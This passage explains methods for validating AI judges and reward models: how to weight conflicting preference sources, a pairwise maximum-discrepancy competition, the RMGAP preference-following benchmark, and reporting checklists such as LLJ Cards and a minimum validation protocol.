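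**Worst-case performance.** A worst-case rule protects such groups and makes sense when the developer doesn't know who will use the assistant. Evaluator 2 is clearly better under this rule. However, one bad source can determine the result. If random errors in a source's labels give it a noise ceiling of 62%, even an excellent evaluator will score low on it. A source can also be unsuitable for measuring the intended quality, as Arena's votes on toxic requests are unsuitable for measuring safety. The developer should therefore exclude unsuitable sources first, and compare each score with that source's baseline and noise ceiling.

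Publishing the three scores separately, without a combined score, shows all the results and lets readers apply their own weights. However, the developer still has to choose an evaluator, and readers may just average the scores. Reporting the weights at which the choice changes can help. If the recruited raters and the advisers share the remaining weight equally, Evaluator 1 has the higher average only when public votes get more than 36% of the weight. Equal weights give public votes 33%, just below that threshold, so Evaluator 2's lead under equal weights is a weak reason to choose it.

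Statistical analysis can inform the choice of weights by showing that a source is noisy, nearly duplicates another, or has prompts unlike those in use. But it can't determine how much worse the evaluator may serve the recruited raters in exchange for serving the public voters better. That is a moral question, and anyone who chooses equal weights is also answering it. Gordienko and colleagues borrow the phrase "unspoken utilitarian principles" for the usual practice of ranking by the mean, which lets one group's gain offset another's loss. Someone who thinks no group should get a nearly useless evaluator can reject the average without disputing any number in the example.

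### Spending new labels where evaluators disagree

When two evaluators choose the same response, a new label can't show which of them is better. If they choose differently on 20% of pairs, and experts side with Evaluator 2 on three-quarters of a random sample of those pairs, Evaluator 2 is 10 points more accurate overall:

0.20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10

For comparing the two evaluators, 100 labels on pairs where they disagree are about as informative as 500 labels on random pairs, but they can't be used to estimate either evaluator's overall accuracy.

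Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, concentrate on the most extreme disagreements. They took 1,000 prompts, collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models, and had ten reward models score them all. They rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B, the discrepancy on a pair of responses is

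|(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|

The discrepancy between two reward models on a pair of responses is the absolute difference between their score margins. If model A scores the responses 0.9 and 0.3, and model B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.3)| = 0.9. For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, the researchers selected the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancies. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better, and a reward model won when it agreed with that judgment and its opponent didn't. The researchers then used a Bradley-Terry model to rank the reward models from these wins.

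The competition needed 450 labels, whereas labelling every pair of responses would have taken 10,000. The practical saving is smaller, since an ordinary validation would label only a random sample of pairs. Still, Luo and colleagues found that the competition's rankings stayed much the same over five runs, while rankings from equally small random samples varied considerably.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its selected pairs, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed on 24.9%. When two reward models choose different responses, one must agree with Claude and the other must disagree, so the average over all the contestants has to be close to 50% (it is 49.9%). The 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the second model is worse than guessing on ordinary pairs.

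Rescaling may also affect which reward model wins. If one model gives a single extreme score, rescaling squeezes its other scores together. The largest discrepancies will then mostly be pairs on which the other model is very confident. Reward models may be more accurate when they are confident, so this selection may favor the other model. Selecting disagreements at random, or rescaling by rank, would reduce this risk.

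Claude is another source of preferences in this method. Luo and colleagues checked 200 pairs with three researchers, whose majority choice matched Claude's on 94.5%. This is reassuring, but three language-processing researchers represent few of the people who use chatbots. In one example, the question is what happens if a single lemming jumps off a cliff, and both answers explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth. Claude preferred the more comprehensive answer. Luo and colleagues treat the reward model's choice of the shorter one as a sign of length bias, but many people would probably prefer it too.

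Other results also give reason not to treat the ranking as final. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, training on the choices of a reward model with the same name as the winner did not improve results with Arena's voters. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* found that judges' rankings changed on the items where they disagreed, and that no judge reliably matched the final human-reviewed label on those items. It concludes that people need to settle such cases. It also suggests choosing judges that agree closely with each other, which would reduce noise but might select judges with the same biases.

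A sensible compromise is to split the new labels among three groups of pairs. A random sample of the pairs on which the evaluators disagree can be used to estimate which evaluator is better, extreme disagreements can help explain why, and a small random sample of the pairs on which they agree can reveal shared mistakes.

### Tests that change the preference

In an ordinary preference dataset, an evaluator can score well by learning one general taste. *RMGAP* prevents this by keeping the responses fixed and changing what the user wants. Each of its 1,097 items starts with four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then reads all four and writes, for each one, a prompt that only that response suits. In one item about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition, and another requests an explanation for teenagers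 at a safety workshop.

An evaluator that ignores the stated preference always ranks the four responses in the same order. Its top-ranked response is the best one for only one prompt in four, so its accuracy is 25%. On pairs it scores exactly 50%, because the better response in any pair becomes the worse one when the prompt changes. A bias toward long answers, lists or formal language can't raise either score, even if every preference dataset shares it.

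The leading evaluators all do better than that, but not by enough to be dependable. This table shows three of the 24 reward models that the researchers tested, a category in which they include prompted language models:

| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | Picks the best of four | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
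| Qwen2.5-7B, scoring each response separately | 43.77% | 20.02% | 44.45% |

The first two evaluators are equally good at finding the right response, but Qwen3-235B usually changes its ranking when the same request is reworded. Either would be a poor choice for a system that must adapt to individual users. Qwen2.5-7B scores lower than an evaluator with fixed preferences would, probably because it often gives two responses the same score and *RMGAP* counts ties as errors.

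A reward model's rank can depend heavily on the choice of test. The two Skywork-V2 models that appear in both *RMGAP*'s main results and the discrepancy competition rank first and second among the smaller models in *RMGAP*, but seventh and tenth out of ten in the competition. They may be good at following stated preferences but score the quality of general answers differently from Claude.

*RMGAP* covers only differences in style and excludes refusals, so it can't show how an evaluator handles conflicts over safety or values. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and the prompts state preferences more clearly than real users usually do. A developer who builds a similar test should also have people try it, because some prompts may suit more than one response.

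### LLJ Cards and the minimum protocol

Researchers have proposed several standards for reporting on AI judges. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) sets out 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final judge and its evaluation. Norman and colleagues propose a much shorter list, the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, based on tests of 21 judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds a checklist that first establishes whether a judge is evaluating model outputs or labelling other text.

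| Matter | LLJ Cards | Minimum protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and use | Define the concept, the criteria and the audience, and state whose values the criteria embed | No requirement |
| Agreement | Report the measures and any baselines | Report kappa or a similar statistic as the main figure |
| Position bias | No specific test | Present each pair in both orders and report the bias |
| Stability | State whether the developer tested reliability | Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0 |
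| Several sources | Report results without aggregation | Use at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness |
| Difficult cases | Include them in the trial set | No requirement |
| When to stop revising the judge | State the criterion | No requirement |

The minimum protocol is easier to follow and check than LLJ Cards, but a developer could complete it without asking whether the judge measures the right quality. LLJ Cards covers that question and whether anyone should measure the concept at all, though developers can still give vague answers. The two proposals therefore work better together.

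Developers also need to adjust some of the protocol's numbers to how they will use the judge. When reliability exceeds 0.95, the protocol calls for checking that position bias is below 0.10. A judge that picks the first response 59% of the time would pass, which may be acceptable if the developer averages results over both orders, but not if each pair appears only once. Temperature 0 makes a language model's output as repeatable as possible, so a judge that will run at a higher temperature needs a reliability test at that temperature.

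Neither proposal covers what to do when two sources give opposite results. In that case, a report also needs the reason for including each source, the predictions and how they turned out, the results on the common sample, and the weights used, along with the values at which the decision would change. If the developer tried several evaluators, prompts or sets of weights, the report should include the rejected ones too, since the best of 20 attempts will look good partly by chance.

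The date and exact version of an AI judge also matter because, as Norman and colleagues warn, providers can change a hosted model without notice. Chehbouni and colleagues ask developers to plan how often they will re-evaluate a judge that stays in use. Keeping the relabelled common sample private makes re-evaluation easier, because the developer can run the new version on the same pairs and compare the results directly.
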